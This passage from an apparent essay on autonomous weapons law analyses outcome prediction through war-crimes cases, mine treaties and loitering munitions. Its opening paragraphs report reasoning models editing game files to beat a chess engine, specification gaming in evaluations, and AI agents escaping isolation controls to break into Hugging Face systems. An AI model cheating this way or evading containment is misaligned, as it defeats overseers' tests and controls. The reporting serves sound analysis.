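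*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), which describes the experiment to contrast it with its own, reports that in a substantial fraction of runs, models trained to reason at length before answering (OpenAI's o1-preview and o3, and DeepSeek's R1) edited the game state or other files instead of losing. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which lack that training, tried something similar only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

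Anyone who predicted that such a run would end with the model in a winning position might have been right, but no chess player would accept the way it got there. The forecast for Deep Blue depended on the assumption that the program could only play legal moves. Nobody needed to state that assumption because Deep Blue had no other options.

The models had next to no chance of beating Stockfish fairly, so the experiment almost invited cheating by setting honesty against success, a conflict that *Explanatory Engagement* deliberately avoids. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often these models cheat in ordinary work. This limitation matters less for weapons, because military orders can contain the same conflict. A commander may order the destruction of a target when every available way of destroying it would kill too many civilians, and obeying the law then means not carrying out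 the order.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same behaviour outside that chess set-up, in reasoning models from all the leading AI companies. Using reinforcement learning to train models to reason increased it substantially, as did letting a model reason for longer on a task. Standard countermeasures applied when a model was used reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it. In most of the test tasks at least one model rarely cheated, so the choice of model matters as well as the task. Without access to the companies' training data, the researchers could not tell whether the models had learned particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them.

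### What a forecast of success leaves out

For a weapon, the difficulty is that success and lawfulness are different sets of results. Let $G$ be the results that count as success under the goal that the designers set, and let $L$, as before, be the lawful bounds. Then

$$P(E \in L \mid C) = P(E \in G \mid C) - P(E \in G, E \notin L \mid C) + P(E \notin G, E \in L \mid C).$$

The first term on the right is the success rate, which performance tests usually measure. The second covers unlawful successes, and the third covers lawful failures, such as a missile that falls in an empty field. Suppose a weapon destroys the radar it was sent against in 98 trials out of 100, but in 10 of those 98 it also does excessive harm to civilians, and the two misses hurt nobody. Its success rate is 98%, but its rate of lawful results is 90%. More trials would not reveal the difference if they recorded only whether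 the radar was destroyed.

A prediction of outcomes therefore covers only the outcomes that someone specified. To include legal limits, designers can build them into the system's goal, or people can impose them from outside.

No program can test for excessive harm or for a military objective, so designers who build these legal limits into a system's goal would have to use a substitute, such as a penalty for each civilian the sensors detect. A learned system could then raise its score by approaching from angles where the sensors detect fewer people. Training could produce this behaviour without any intent to deceive, because it favours whatever scores well.

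A limit imposed from outside doesn't require the system to weigh anything. The rule that stopped KataGo from passing was such a limit, and it ended the passing attack, although it did nothing about rings. These limits hold only if the system cannot alter them or get round them, and in Palisade's chess game the models had access to the files. A similar failure happened outside a game in July 2026. AI agents in a test of hacking skill got past the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

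The safest limits don't depend on software. A small fuel tank keeps a missile within a certain radius whatever its program computes, and a crew that launches only where there are no civilians rules out most of the ways the weapon could achieve its goal unlawfully.

### Whether narrow weapons are safer

Most weapons software does one job and has few actions available, and the armed forces can freeze it before they deploy it. Someone who relies on outcome prediction can fairly reply that such software has much less room for surprises than a language model with access to a computer.

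This reply is strong against tampering, because a guidance system that can only steer and detonate cannot edit its own score. KataGo could only place a stone or pass, and it won or lost all those thousands of games by legal moves. But limiting a weapon's actions does not remove the ten unlawful successes in the example above, which require only a radar with civilians near it and a goal that leaves them out.

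Narrowing a weapon's task and freezing its software are weaker safeguards against defeat by an opponent, because KataGo was itself narrow and frozen, with few permitted actions, and still lost. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because it ought to be easy to defend, since the programs far outplay people and an attacker can make only legal moves. Freezing the software keeps test results applicable to the program in use, but it also lets an enemy train against an unchanging target, as Wang and colleagues' attacker did.

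Some evidence suggests that smaller settings are safer. The ring attack won only on boards of at least 12 by 12 points, where the attacker has room to build a ring. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied programs that had learned small games by self-play, and let an attacker remove some of their available moves. In versions of a simplified poker game, removing well-chosen moves did 2.2 times as much damage as removing random ones when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. But the programs were vulnerable even in the small games, and longer training did not help them recover.

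An enemy in war has a harder time than the Go researchers, who had a copy of KataGo and could play it as often as they liked. An enemy might have to capture a weapon first, and could not stage millions of engagements. The attacking program's poor results against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that secrecy gives some protection. But Pelrine didn't need a copy of the program he beat 14 times, because he had studied a similar one that was public.

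How much this matters for the lawful bounds depends on what the enemy wants. Usually the enemy will want the weapon to miss, and a miss may harm nobody. It is worse if the enemy gains when the weapon hits the wrong thing. The enemy might, for instance, set up a decoy radar next to an occupied school, and the weapon would then record the strike as a success.

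## The rockets fired at Zagreb in 1995

A weapon without any software can still have effects that its users cannot keep within lawful bounds. In the spring of 1995, Serb separatists under their president, Milan Martić, held part of Croatia, which they called the Republic of Serbian Krajina. On 1 May the Croatian army began an offensive that took Western Slavonia from them in about four days. On 2 and 3 May, Martić's forces fired M-87 Orkan rockets at Zagreb, the Croatian capital. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which also tried Galić, convicted Martić of ordering the attack.

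ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2007) found that the first rockets landed without warning on the morning of 2 May. They struck streets in the city centre, a tram, a school and a village near the airport, killing five people and injuring at least 160. At midday on 3 May, more rockets fell around the Croatian National Theatre and a children's hospital. They killed two more people, one of them a police officer trying to defuse a bomblet outside the hospital, and injured 54.

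The Orkan is an unguided rocket, meant mainly for soldiers and armoured vehicles as targets. Each rocket fired at Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet held 420 pellets that could kill at up to ten metres. The warhead opens 800 to 1,000 metres above the ground and scatters its bomblets over about two hectares. The crews fired from 47 to 51 kilometres away, at the limit of the rocket's 50-kilometre range. At that distance, the point where the warhead opens can be off by about 1,000 metres in any direction.

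An Orkan rocket makes no decisions and flies along an arc that follows from known physics. Its crew can look up the settings in firing tables, so it isn't mysterious in the way AlphaGo's moves were. The crew still can't say exactly where it will land, because small errors grow over 50 kilometres. The launch was unlawful because nobody could confine the rockets to places the attackers were allowed to hit.

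### The size of the spread and the size of the targets

Martić's lawyers argued that the ministries of the interior and defence, the presidential palace and Plešo airport were military targets in Zagreb. On 2 May his army had told the Yugoslav army that it had fired eight rockets at the palace, the Ministry of Defence and the airport. Of these three, only the airport was hit, by one bomblet that landed in a parking lot.

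A witness put the Ministry of Defence complex at 300 by 400 metres, which is 12 hectares. Jožef Poje, an artillery expert who testified for the prosecution, used the firing tables to work out the spread at 49 kilometres. He got an ellipse extending 972 metres from its centre in one direction and 1,032 metres in the other. Its area is

$$\pi \times 0.972 \times 1.032 \approx 3.15 \text{ km}^2,$$

or 315 hectares, about 26 times the area of the complex. Suppose a crew aims at the middle of the ministry. If the warhead is equally likely to open anywhere in the ellipse, the chance that it opens over the complex is 12/315, or about 4%. Rockets probably cluster around the aiming point, though, and that improves the odds. If they follow a bell curve and the edge of the ellipse lies three standard deviations out, the chance rises to about 16%.

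The part of the ellipse outside the complex is a city centre on a working day, and even a warhead that opens over the complex may drop bomblets there. The bomblets cover two hectares, a circle with a radius of about 80 metres, so the warhead has to open at least 80 metres inside the boundary for all of them to land within the complex. The chance of that is about 1% if the rockets spread evenly and 5% if they cluster.

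The airport was a bigger target and so easier to hit. But the village of Plešo lies about 500 metres from it, well within the rockets' spread, and the attack injured a man at his house there.

Martić appealed, and in ICTY's *Prosecutor v. Milan Martić* (2008) his lawyers offered a much smaller ellipse, 180 by 165 metres, from a memorandum by United Nations military observers. The appeals judges rejected the figure because the memorandum did not explain how it was calculated, and the spread depends on the firing range. They added that even an ellipse of that size would hardly make the trial judges' finding unreasonable. This second argument is harder to accept, at least for the ministry. If the two figures are distances from the centre, the ellipse covers about nine hectares, and a rocket aimed at the middle of the complex would usually open over the complex, although some bomblets would still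 fall in the streets outside. Poje's calculation supports the finding much better than this argument does.

### A finding about the rocket at that range

The trial judges concluded that the Orkan could not hit specific targets because of its design and the distance from which the crews had fired it. They also called it, without qualification, an indiscriminate weapon. They said that using it in a densely populated area such as Zagreb would cause severe casualties. The appeals judges upheld the finding "in the circumstances of the case", so the ruling does not make every use of the rocket unlawful.

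If a crew fired the same rocket over the same distance at an armoured division spread across an empty plain, the landing point would be just as hard to foresee, but any point in the 315 hectares would be acceptable. In the notation used earlier, the judges were assessing $P(E \in L \mid C)$ for one particular $C$, a launch from about 50 kilometres into a capital city. A shorter range would have reduced the spread.

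Someone who thinks the law requires action prediction can still cite the case, because the judges asked whether the rocket could hit a specific target and, once they found it could not, treated the presence of military targets in Zagreb as irrelevant. Article 51's rule on indiscriminate attacks does require an attacker to direct each attack at a specific military objective, and an Orkan fired from 50 kilometres could not be directed at a single tank even on the empty plain. But a division covering several square kilometres is also a military objective. The precision required therefore depends on the size of the objective and who is nearby, and a commander can meet that requirement without knowing which part of the division the rocket will strike.

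Martić's lawyers also pointed out that his army's only other long-range rocket system was the more powerful Luna. The appeals judges thought this irrelevant to whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. So an army with no weapon accurate enough for a target in a city can't justify using an inaccurate one by saying it was the best available.

### From the rocket's spread to Martić's intent

A person who orders an unlawful attack is not necessarily guilty of a crime. Under the law on attacks, the standard is what a reasonably well-informed person would have expected, but a criminal court must also establish the accused's state of mind. The tribunal applied two tests to Martić, one for ordering a crime and one for attacking civilians.

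A person who orders an attack is liable for a crime committed in carrying it out if he intended the crime or was aware of a "substantial likelihood" that it would happen. Martić argued that the trial judges had not specified how much risk was enough. The ICTY appeals judges replied that the trial judges had applied the settled standard. Under that standard, knowing of some risk, however low, is not enough, but a person who gives an order while aware of a substantial likelihood is regarded as accepting the crime.

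The crime of attacking civilians requires a wilful attack. The trial judges relied on the ICRC's Commentary, which counts recklessness as wilful and describes it as accepting that a result may happen without being certain that it will. Ordinary negligence or a failure to foresee the result is not enough.

The judges' reasoning had four steps:

1. The rocket could not hit specific targets from that distance.
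2. Zagreb was full of civilians, so firing it there would kill and injure many of them.
3. Martić knew this.
4. He gave the order anyway, and so wilfully made the civilian population the object of attack.

The fourth step relies on a principle from the Galić appeal, that judges may infer a direct attack on civilians from the indiscriminate character of the weapon. The Galić ruling drew on a 1996 pretrial decision in Martić's case, which treated the cluster warhead as evidence of his intent. Judges decide case by case whether to draw this inference, and may also weigh how many victims there were, who they were, and whether the attackers tried to take precautions.

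Martić disputed the third step, saying that he lacked the military knowledge to judge the Orkan's effects and had not been in charge of choosing weapons. Poje had conceded that not everyone knows what an Orkan does. The appeals judges pointed to Martić's position as president and leader of the army, and to a letter he sent in 1993 to Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, about moving Luna rockets for possible attacks on Zagreb. Martić had also told the American ambassador that attacking the city was an option, and the ambassador had warned him that a rocket attack would be a crime. After the shelling, Martić threatened a United Nations envoy with rocket attacks that would kill 100,000 people.

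Most of this evidence shows that Martić was willing to attack a city, and less of it shows whether he knew how widely an Orkan scatters. The evidence that he knew this by 3 May is much stronger, because news coverage of the first attack had already shown what the rockets did when he had them fired again.

Martić could be liable without foreseeing which streets the bomblets would fall on or whom they would kill. For the murder charges, it was enough that he knew deaths were a probable consequence. His liability rested on a prediction about outcomes, that firing this weapon at Zagreb from that position would very probably kill civilians. The same reasoning could apply to a commander who does not understand how a learning weapon works but has seen what it did the last time it was used.

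The test leaves a gap for weapons that fail rarely. Courts have not attached a number to "substantial likelihood", but a 1% risk probably would not qualify. A commander could therefore order many attacks that each carry that risk without meeting the test in any of them, even if at least one was likely to have an unlawful result. Like the gap in command responsibility, this gap concerns punishment.

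Martić also claimed that the shelling was a lawful reprisal, meaning an otherwise unlawful act meant to make the other side stop breaking the law. IRMCT's *Reprisal*, an entry in the case database of the tribunal's successor, explains that the judges rejected this because the shelling was not a last resort and he had given no formal warning. The trial judges acquitted him of persecution over Zagreb because they weren't convinced that he had chosen the victims for their ethnicity. IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, reported that the appeals judges confirmed his 35-year sentence in October 2008. The sentence also covered years of killings and expulsions elsewhere.

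### The 200-metre margin in the Gotovina case

The judges in Martić's case used the weapon's known spread to infer what the person who ordered its use must have expected. In another case from the same war, judges tried to infer what gunners had aimed at from where their shells had landed. Ante Gotovina commanded Croatian forces in Operation Storm, the August 1995 offensive that retook most of the Krajina. His trial judges found that his artillery had unlawfully shelled four towns, including Knin, the Krajina's capital, and that this had driven out some 20,000 civilians. They sentenced him to 24 years in prison.

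Their main evidence was a map of impact sites. According to the appeals judgment, ICTY (2012), the trial judges assumed that any shell landing within 200 metres of a legitimate target had been aimed at that target. They treated impacts farther away as evidence of an unlawful attack.

Nobody had testified that 200 metres was the right figure. Voudouri, in *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Gotovina and Markač*, reproduces the appeals judges' review of the estimates that witnesses had given:

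| Witness | Weapon | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Konings | 155-mm guns, at 14.5 km | 18 to 60 m |
| Marko Rajčić | 130-mm guns | 70 to 75 m |
| Andrew Leslie | Croatian artillery, first shot | 400 m |

The guns that the trial judges had located were 18 to 27 kilometres from the towns, farther than in Konings's example. The Croatian army had also used rocket launchers that were less accurate than the guns. The trial judges had rejected Leslie's 400-metre margin partly because he had not allowed for factors such as wind and air temperature, but they had not allowed for them either. According to Gotovina, only 13 impacts would have fallen outside a 400-metre margin.

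Some simple statistics show why the figure matters so much. Suppose shells scatter around the aiming point in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction. The chance that a shell lands more than a distance $r$ from the aiming point is then

$$P(R > r) = e^{-r^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

If $\sigma$ is 60 metres, only 0.4% of shells miss by more than 200 metres, so a crater that far from any target is good evidence that the gunners were aiming at something else. If $\sigma$ is 200 metres, 61% of shells miss by more than that, so the same crater is very weak evidence of this.

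According to SENSE, a news agency that covered the tribunal, twelve military experts objected that military practice has no such limit and that, even if it did, only 4% of the shells had missed military targets by the trial court's own standard. In the formula, a 4% rate corresponds to a $\sigma$ of about 79 metres, close to Rajčić's estimate for the 130-mm guns. Fairly accurate guns, always aimed at lawful targets, could therefore have produced that many distant craters. The 4% is uncertain, because the trial judges could establish the exact point of impact for only a minority of the shells that fell on Knin.

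The prosecution's argument was stronger for the farthest impacts, some of which were 700 to 800 metres from any target the judges had identified. Guns with a $\sigma$ of 79 metres would almost never miss by that much. The majority of the appeals judges answered that the gunners might have been firing at moving military vehicles. That possibility, and the lack of a reliable error figure, left reasonable doubt even about the distant craters.

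All five appeals judges agreed that the trial judges had been wrong to adopt the 200-metre standard, according to the ICTY's *Judgement Summary*. They disagreed about what followed from that error, and by three votes to two they acquitted Gotovina and his co-accused, Mladen Markač, on all counts.

The appeals judges objected to the 200-metre figure in Gotovina's case because it covered every weapon and every range and no evidence supported it. They didn't object to using numbers. The tribunal had upheld Martić's conviction on the basis of an error of about 1,000 metres, which came from the firing tables for that rocket at nearly the distance from which the crews had fired it. A single accuracy figure for a learned weapon would have the same defect as the 200-metre figure if a court applied it to every kind of target and terrain.

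The majority did not suggest a better margin. The prosecution also argued at the appeal hearing that some types of artillery are inherently indiscriminate in towns, but it had left this argument out of its written submissions, and the judges declined to consider it.

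## Mines, whose individual explosions nobody predicts

The crews who fired on Zagreb could not predict where their rockets would land. A soldier who lays a mine knows where it is, but not when it will explode or who will set it off. It may kill an enemy soldier the next morning or a farmer twenty years later.

A mine's mechanism is easy to predict. An engineer can say how much weight will set off a given pressure plate, so in the notation used earlier $P(A = a^* \mid s)$ is close to 1 for each situation $s$. The soldier doesn't know $s$ and can't learn it by studying the mine, because it depends on who comes along the path.

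### One hour for a drifting mine

Navies used sea mines heavily in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–1905. According to *Hague Convention (VIII) on Submarine Mines, 1907*, an entry in the Swedish legal database lagen.nu, this made governments want a treaty to protect neutral trade. They concluded Hague Convention VIII, which covers mines that explode when a ship touches them, in October 1907. In its preamble, the parties concede that they could not ban these mines at the time and could only restrict them.

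The text published by the US State Department forbids unanchored mines unless they become harmless "one hour at most" after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings, and torpedoes must become harmless once they have missed.

Limiting how long a drifting mine stays live also limits where it can explode. In a two-knot current, the mine travels about 3.7 kilometres in an hour, so a ship farther away than that is safe from it. A mine that stayed live for a month could drift more than 2,600 kilometres in the same current.

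The parties must take every possible precaution to protect peaceful shipping from anchored mines. If they stop watching the mines, they must tell shipowners where the danger zones are as soon as military needs allow, and after the war they must do their utmost to remove the mines. No article requires a navy to say which ship will strike a mine, or when.

Under the Convention, countries that did not yet own mines of the required design only had to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", and the rules applied only if every country fighting in the war was a party. *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, a US Naval War College article, finds that the treaty has therefore never strictly applied in any war, though it has influenced the customary law on sea mines. The treaty also leaves out influence mines, which a passing ship sets off without contact, for example through its magnetic field. Such mines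 are still in use. Fletcher (2026), in *US blows up Iranian drone in struggle against magnetic mines*, reports fighting over efforts to clear the Strait of Hormuz in November 2026.

### Judging the placement

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty under which governments also discuss autonomous weapons, has a protocol on landmines. The parties rewrote it in May 1996, and lawyers call the new version Amended Protocol II. It entered into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations' record of which states have joined, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*.

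*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* defines the indiscriminate use of mines in nearly the words that Article 51 of Additional Protocol I uses for attacks, including the rule on excessive civilian harm. But it applies them to "any placement" of a mine, meaning the act of laying it. Suppose soldiers mine a track that, as far as they can reasonably tell, only enemy supply trucks use, and a month later a lost motorist drives onto it. The death doesn't show that the placement was indiscriminate, because the soldiers had to forecast what the minefield would do, not each explosion in it.

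That forecast must cover a long period, however, because a party deciding on precautions must weigh, among other things, the effect on local civilians "for the duration of the minefield". For a shell, the period to consider is a few seconds.

Amended Protocol II gives armies a choice for anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand. They can fence, mark and watch the area to keep civilians out, and clear the mines before leaving, or they can use mines that disable themselves to a standard in the treaty's Technical Annex. Mines that aircraft or artillery scatter must always meet this standard, presumably because nobody can fence the area before the mines land.

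A party that loses a mined area to an enemy attack no longer has to guard or clear it. The force that takes over must keep up the protection, but only "to the maximum extent feasible", and it may not know where all the mines are, so the protection is weakest when the front line moves.

Amended Protocol II also requires records of minefields. For mines laid by hand, the records must give the minefield's location relative to at least two reference points and, where feasible, the exact position of every mine. For scattered mines, the records need only give an estimated area, the number and type of mines, when they were laid and how long they take to self-destruct.

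### Ten thousand scattered mines

The Technical Annex allows no more than 10% of activated mines to fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up that makes it inoperable, usually when a part such as a battery runs out. With both features, no more than one mine in a thousand may still function 120 days after laying.

If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after 30 days and up to 10 may still work after 120 days. The figures also fix how good the back-up has to be. If $q$ is the chance that the back-up fails in a mine that has not self-destructed, and 10% have not, then

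$$0.10 \times q \leq 0.001,$$

so $q$ can be at most 1%.

We can compare the danger over time by multiplying the number of live mines by the number of days they stay live. The table gives the maximum that the Annex permits.

| Period | Live mines, at most | Mine-days, at most |
|---|---|---|
| First 30 days | 10,000 | 300,000 |
| Days 31 to 120 | 1,000 | 90,000 |
| The following ten years | 10 | 36,500 |

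The total is 426,500 mine-days. Ten thousand mines that never switched off would accumulate 37.7 million over the same period, so the Annex removes about 99% of the exposure. About 70% of the remaining exposure falls in the first 30 days, when every mine may be live and a child can set one off as easily as a soldier can.

The figures are design requirements, and an army in the field may get worse results. After 120 days, up to 990 of the remaining mines will no longer work but will still contain explosive, and a deminer who cannot tell them from the ten live ones has to treat all of them as dangerous. States could postpone compliance for older stocks until December 2007, nine years after the treaty took effect.

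The rules are looser for scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruct mechanism only "to the extent feasible". Common Dreams' *'Heinous Weapons'* reports that in March 2026 the investigative group Bellingcat judged from photographs that American Gator anti-tank mines had landed near the Iranian city of Shiraz. These mines have timers that destroy them within hours, days or weeks, but a man reportedly died when he picked one up beside his car.

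Bruun and colleagues observe that IHL sets no maximum failure rate. This is true of weapons in general, but Amended Protocol II sets one for some mines. Its percentages limit how long a mine stays dangerous. They don't supply a value for $\varepsilon$, the acceptable chance of an unlawful result, and the person who lays the mine still has to judge whom it is likely to harm in that time.

### A ban on mines that people set off

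Campaigners thought these limits inadequate. *Introduction*, by Article 36, a disarmament group named after the provision on legal reviews, describes the 1996 amendment as a failure to prohibit anti-personnel mines. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) attributes this failure to the rules of the CCW talks, which required every state to agree when the heaviest users of mines would not. In October 1996 Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, invited governments to negotiate a ban outside that system and return to Ottawa within fourteen months to sign it. In December 1997, 122 countries signed.

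UNMAS's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer* commits each party "never under any circumstances" to use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. It defines these as mines that explode through the presence, proximity or contact of a person and will injure or kill. A mine that a soldier sets off by remote control after seeing who is there falls outside the definition.

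The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines whatever their failure rate, so even one that reliably destroyed itself after an hour would be illegal. The preamble bases the ban on the harm that mines do, mostly to civilians and for years after armies lay them, and on the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. The harm falls so heavily on civilians because anyone's footstep can set off a mine.

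The Convention has achieved a great deal. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that 94 countries have finished destroying their stocks, totaling more than 55 million mines, and that 32 have cleared every known minefield. In 2025, though, mines and other explosive remnants of war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020. Among those whose status was known, 84% were civilians. Because the count includes improvised mines and unexploded shells, it is poor evidence of how mines that meet the Annex's standard would perform.

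### Five withdrawals and a suspension

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, saying that security on NATO's eastern flank had "fundamentally deteriorated", as ABC News' *Poland and Baltic states recommend leaving antipersonnel land mine treaty* reported. Finland joined them. The withdrawals, the first in the treaty's history, took effect in December 2025 for the three Baltic states, January 2026 for Finland and February 2026 for Poland.

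*Legality and Reality* (Delval and Rogers, 2026), a brief from an Estonian think tank, explains that Russia's neighbours wanted to leave the mine ban treaty while they lawfully could. A party can leave six months after giving notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains bound until the war is over.

Minefields slow an attacker and channel troops into places that artillery covers. Dense Russian minefields helped to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. A commander who relies on this effect is predicting an outcome, that the minefield will delay an advance, and does not need to know which mine will explode. Delval and Rogers add that attackers' uncertainty about where the mines are is part of the effect.

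Ukraine was already at war and could not withdraw. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the Convention. It had argued that its present circumstances "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when it joined. Delval and Rogers read this as an appeal to the general rule that a fundamental change of circumstances can release a state from a treaty. They find the argument hard to sustain because the Convention's purpose is to restrain the use of mines in war whatever the circumstances. Abramson (2026) reports in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the other parties rejected the suspension in December 2025. Human Rights Watch reports that Ukraine has since produced and used new mines, some of them delivered by drone.

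The United States never joined the Convention. Abramson reports that a Pentagon directive of 2 December 2025 lifted geographic restrictions on U.S. use of mines and let senior commanders decide where to use "non-persistent" mines, which disable themselves. This approach is close to that of Amended Protocol II.

None of these governments claimed that civilians were now safe from mines. The departures are evidence that states sometimes leave a ban on a useful weapon when they feel threatened, but they have little to do with how well a soldier must foresee a mine's effects. Meanwhile, Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga have recently joined the ban.

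### What mines imply for autonomous weapons

The law on mines gives considerable support to outcome prediction. The treaties of 1907 and 1996 both permit the use of mines even though the user will not know what sets off a particular one. They require limits on how long a mine stays dangerous and precautions about its location, and the 1996 treaty adds a maximum failure rate. The equivalent for an autonomous weapon would be limits on where and how long it operates, with a tested error rate.

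The Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines but not anti-vehicle mines, although soldiers who lay either kind don't know who will set them off. This suggests that the ban is in effect aimed at mines whose target profile any person matches, rather than at ignorance of individual explosions. The argument isn't conclusive, because the exemption may only reflect what armies were willing to give up, and because buses and tractors can set off anti-vehicle mines too.

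Opponents of autonomous weapons can answer that governments tried limits on mines and, within two years, most of them preferred a ban. The limits depended on soldiers fencing and recording minefields during a war, and made exceptions for ground lost to the enemy and old stocks of mines. Rules that let an autonomous weapon operate only in a certain area or under supervision would also depend on soldiers following them during a war. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons work by consensus, as the talks on limiting mines did.

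The dates weaken this answer, because the 122 countries signed the ban a year before Amended Protocol II took effect, when nobody had yet seen how well its limits worked. The evidence that persuaded them came from decades of mines without timers, often in unmarked fields. The Ottawa Convention's preamble welcomes the amended protocol and urges states to ratify it. The signatories reasonably judged that armies would not keep to the limits, or that the remaining harm would be too great, but they had not measured either.

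Mines differ from weapons that search for their targets. A flying weapon runs out of fuel in hours or days, so it mostly avoids the harm that mines do for years afterwards. Some flying weapons can be more selective than a pressure plate, and an operator may be able to call them back. But a searching weapon moves, while a mine stays where someone put it. A mine's designers also know exactly what will set it off, whereas nobody can list everything that matches a learned system's target profile.

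Failure rates are harder to carry over as well. Mine timers usually fail independently, so a failure rate of one in a thousand means about ten failures in ten thousand mines. Ten thousand drones running the same software will tend to make the same mistake. If that software misidentifies a certain make of grain trailer as a rocket launcher, tests that rarely included the trailer might show an error rate of 0.1%, but in a district where every farm has one, most of the drones' targets could be trailers.

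## Loitering munitions, whose users do not know which target will be hit

A loitering munition is a small aircraft that carries a warhead. It circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. The best-known model that attacks without anyone's approval is the Harpy, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) began developing in the 1980s to destroy air-defence radars. IAI's sales brochure, *HARPY* (2025), describes it as a "fully autonomous and independent weapon system". *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) lists Israel, China, India, South Korea and Turkey as its users.

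Soldiers who lay a mine at least know where it will explode. The crew that launches a Harpy doesn't know even that.

*An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) found no other loitering munition in service. Watts and Bode's catalogue covers 24 models, though not all of them found a buyer. Its companion report, *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, explains that for many of the newer models an operator is supposed to authorise each strike over a radio link and can also use the link to call the strike off. The operator of IAI's Harop, for example, watches a video feed, picks the target and can abort the dive.

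### What the user settles and what stays open

From the descriptions that Watts and Bode collected, a Harpy attack goes like this:

1. The crew programs the area where the Harpy will circle, which can be up to 200 kilometres away. It flies there by itself.
2. They specify the radio frequencies that will count as an enemy radar. This is the target profile.
3. The fuel sets a time limit of about nine hours. In a newer version, the Harpy NG, the crew can also program a secondary target, or a place to ditch, in case the first search finds nothing.
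4. When the Harpy's receiver picks up a matching signal, the Harpy homes in on the source and dives on it. Nobody approves the attack.
5. If the radar shuts down first, the Harpy breaks off and goes back to circling.

The user therefore chooses the area, the period and the kind of target, but not which radar the Harpy will hit or exactly when. That depends largely on the enemy, since the Harpy cannot home in on a radar that is never switched on. IAI advertises as an advantage that an army can launch a Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location".

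Scharre and Horowitz point out that a loitering munition's sensor and algorithm may be no more sophisticated than those of an ordinary guided missile. They compare the Harpy with the HARM, an American anti-radar missile that stays in the air for about four and a half minutes. A pilot has to fire a HARM at a radar he already knows about, or he wastes it. The Harpy can search for hours, so its user doesn't need to know of any particular radar.

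Like a mine, the Harpy responds predictably to a given signal, but its user can't foresee which signal it will detect. The Harpy's target profile covers only radio emissions, not who lives next to the transmitter.

### A profile learned from pictures

Instead of a list of frequencies, a weapon that uses machine learning would have software trained to recognise, for example, a tank in a camera image. Public evidence about such weapons is much poorer because it comes mostly from manufacturers and their critics.

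The Turkish company STM makes a small attack drone called the Kargu. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that the Kargu uses AI-based computer vision to identify and track targets. Whether it has ever attacked by itself is unconfirmed. A United Nations panel of experts suggested that it had been used in an autonomous mode, but according to CEPA the panel could offer no evidence for this. STM later stated that a human operator has to engage the target, and an engineer on the project told CEPA's writer the same in private. *Slippery Slope* (2021), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, quotes an earlier claim by STM that the Kargu could "autonomously fire-and-forget through the entry of target coordinates". Even that claim is weaker than it sounds, because a person who enters the coordinates has chosen the place to strike, as with many guided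 missiles.

IAI makes a broader claim for the Mini Harpy, a smaller relative of the Harpy that carries a camera as well as a radar seeker. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) advertises "automatic search and engagement of both stationary and moving targets of all types". In earlier accounts cited by Watts and Bode, the Mini Harpy attacked by itself only when it homed in on a radar signal, and an operator guided it against everything else. IAI may have automated more of the process since then, or its marketing may have become less accurate. The claim doesn't establish that the recognition software is learned, or that any army lets it attack vehicles without an operator. Watts and Bode warn that they cannot know which advertised features armies use, and Anews, a Turkish news outlet, noted in November 2026 that public information often leaves the human role in individual attacks unclear.

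The Harpy is therefore the firmer case, though a learned profile would add a difficulty that the Harpy lacks. A commander can read a list of frequencies and know which signals will trigger an attack. With a trained network, the commander may intend "any tank in this valley", but the weapon will attack whatever the network scores as a tank, and only testing can show how the two differ.

### When the choice of target is the result

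In chess, a move and a win are different kinds of thing, so it is easy to say that one matters and the other doesn't. For an autonomous weapon, actions and results are harder to separate. Predicting which target the weapon will select means predicting its action, but it also means predicting part of the result, because the law judges an attack partly by what it is directed at.

Let $T$ be the object that the Harpy strikes and $K$ the set of enemy radars in its area. If there are six radars and each is equally likely to be hit, a user who trusts the weapon can say

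$$P(T \in K \mid C) \approx 1,$$

while for any one radar $t^*$

$$P(T = t^* \mid C) = \frac{1}{6}.$$

Both statements describe the same outcome, but one is more specific. If the law requires the user to foresee only that the weapon will hit "an enemy radar in this valley", the user can do that. If the user must foresee that it will hit "the radar on the north ridge", predicting the outcome amounts to predicting the weapon's action, and the user will be wrong five times out of six.

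### This object, or any object of this kind

Article 51(4) requires an attacker to direct an attack at "a specific military objective". Governments that otherwise disagree widely, including Argentina and the United States, accept that an autonomous weapon must be capable of this. They don't agree on what "specific" means, and Bruun and colleagues found that the standard legal commentaries don't explain it.

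Lawyers have traditionally taken the phrase to mean one person or object that the attacker has identified as a lawful target. Some legal experts at the Stockholm workshop wanted to keep that meaning for autonomous weapons. Bruun and colleagues don't name these experts or attribute the reading to any government.

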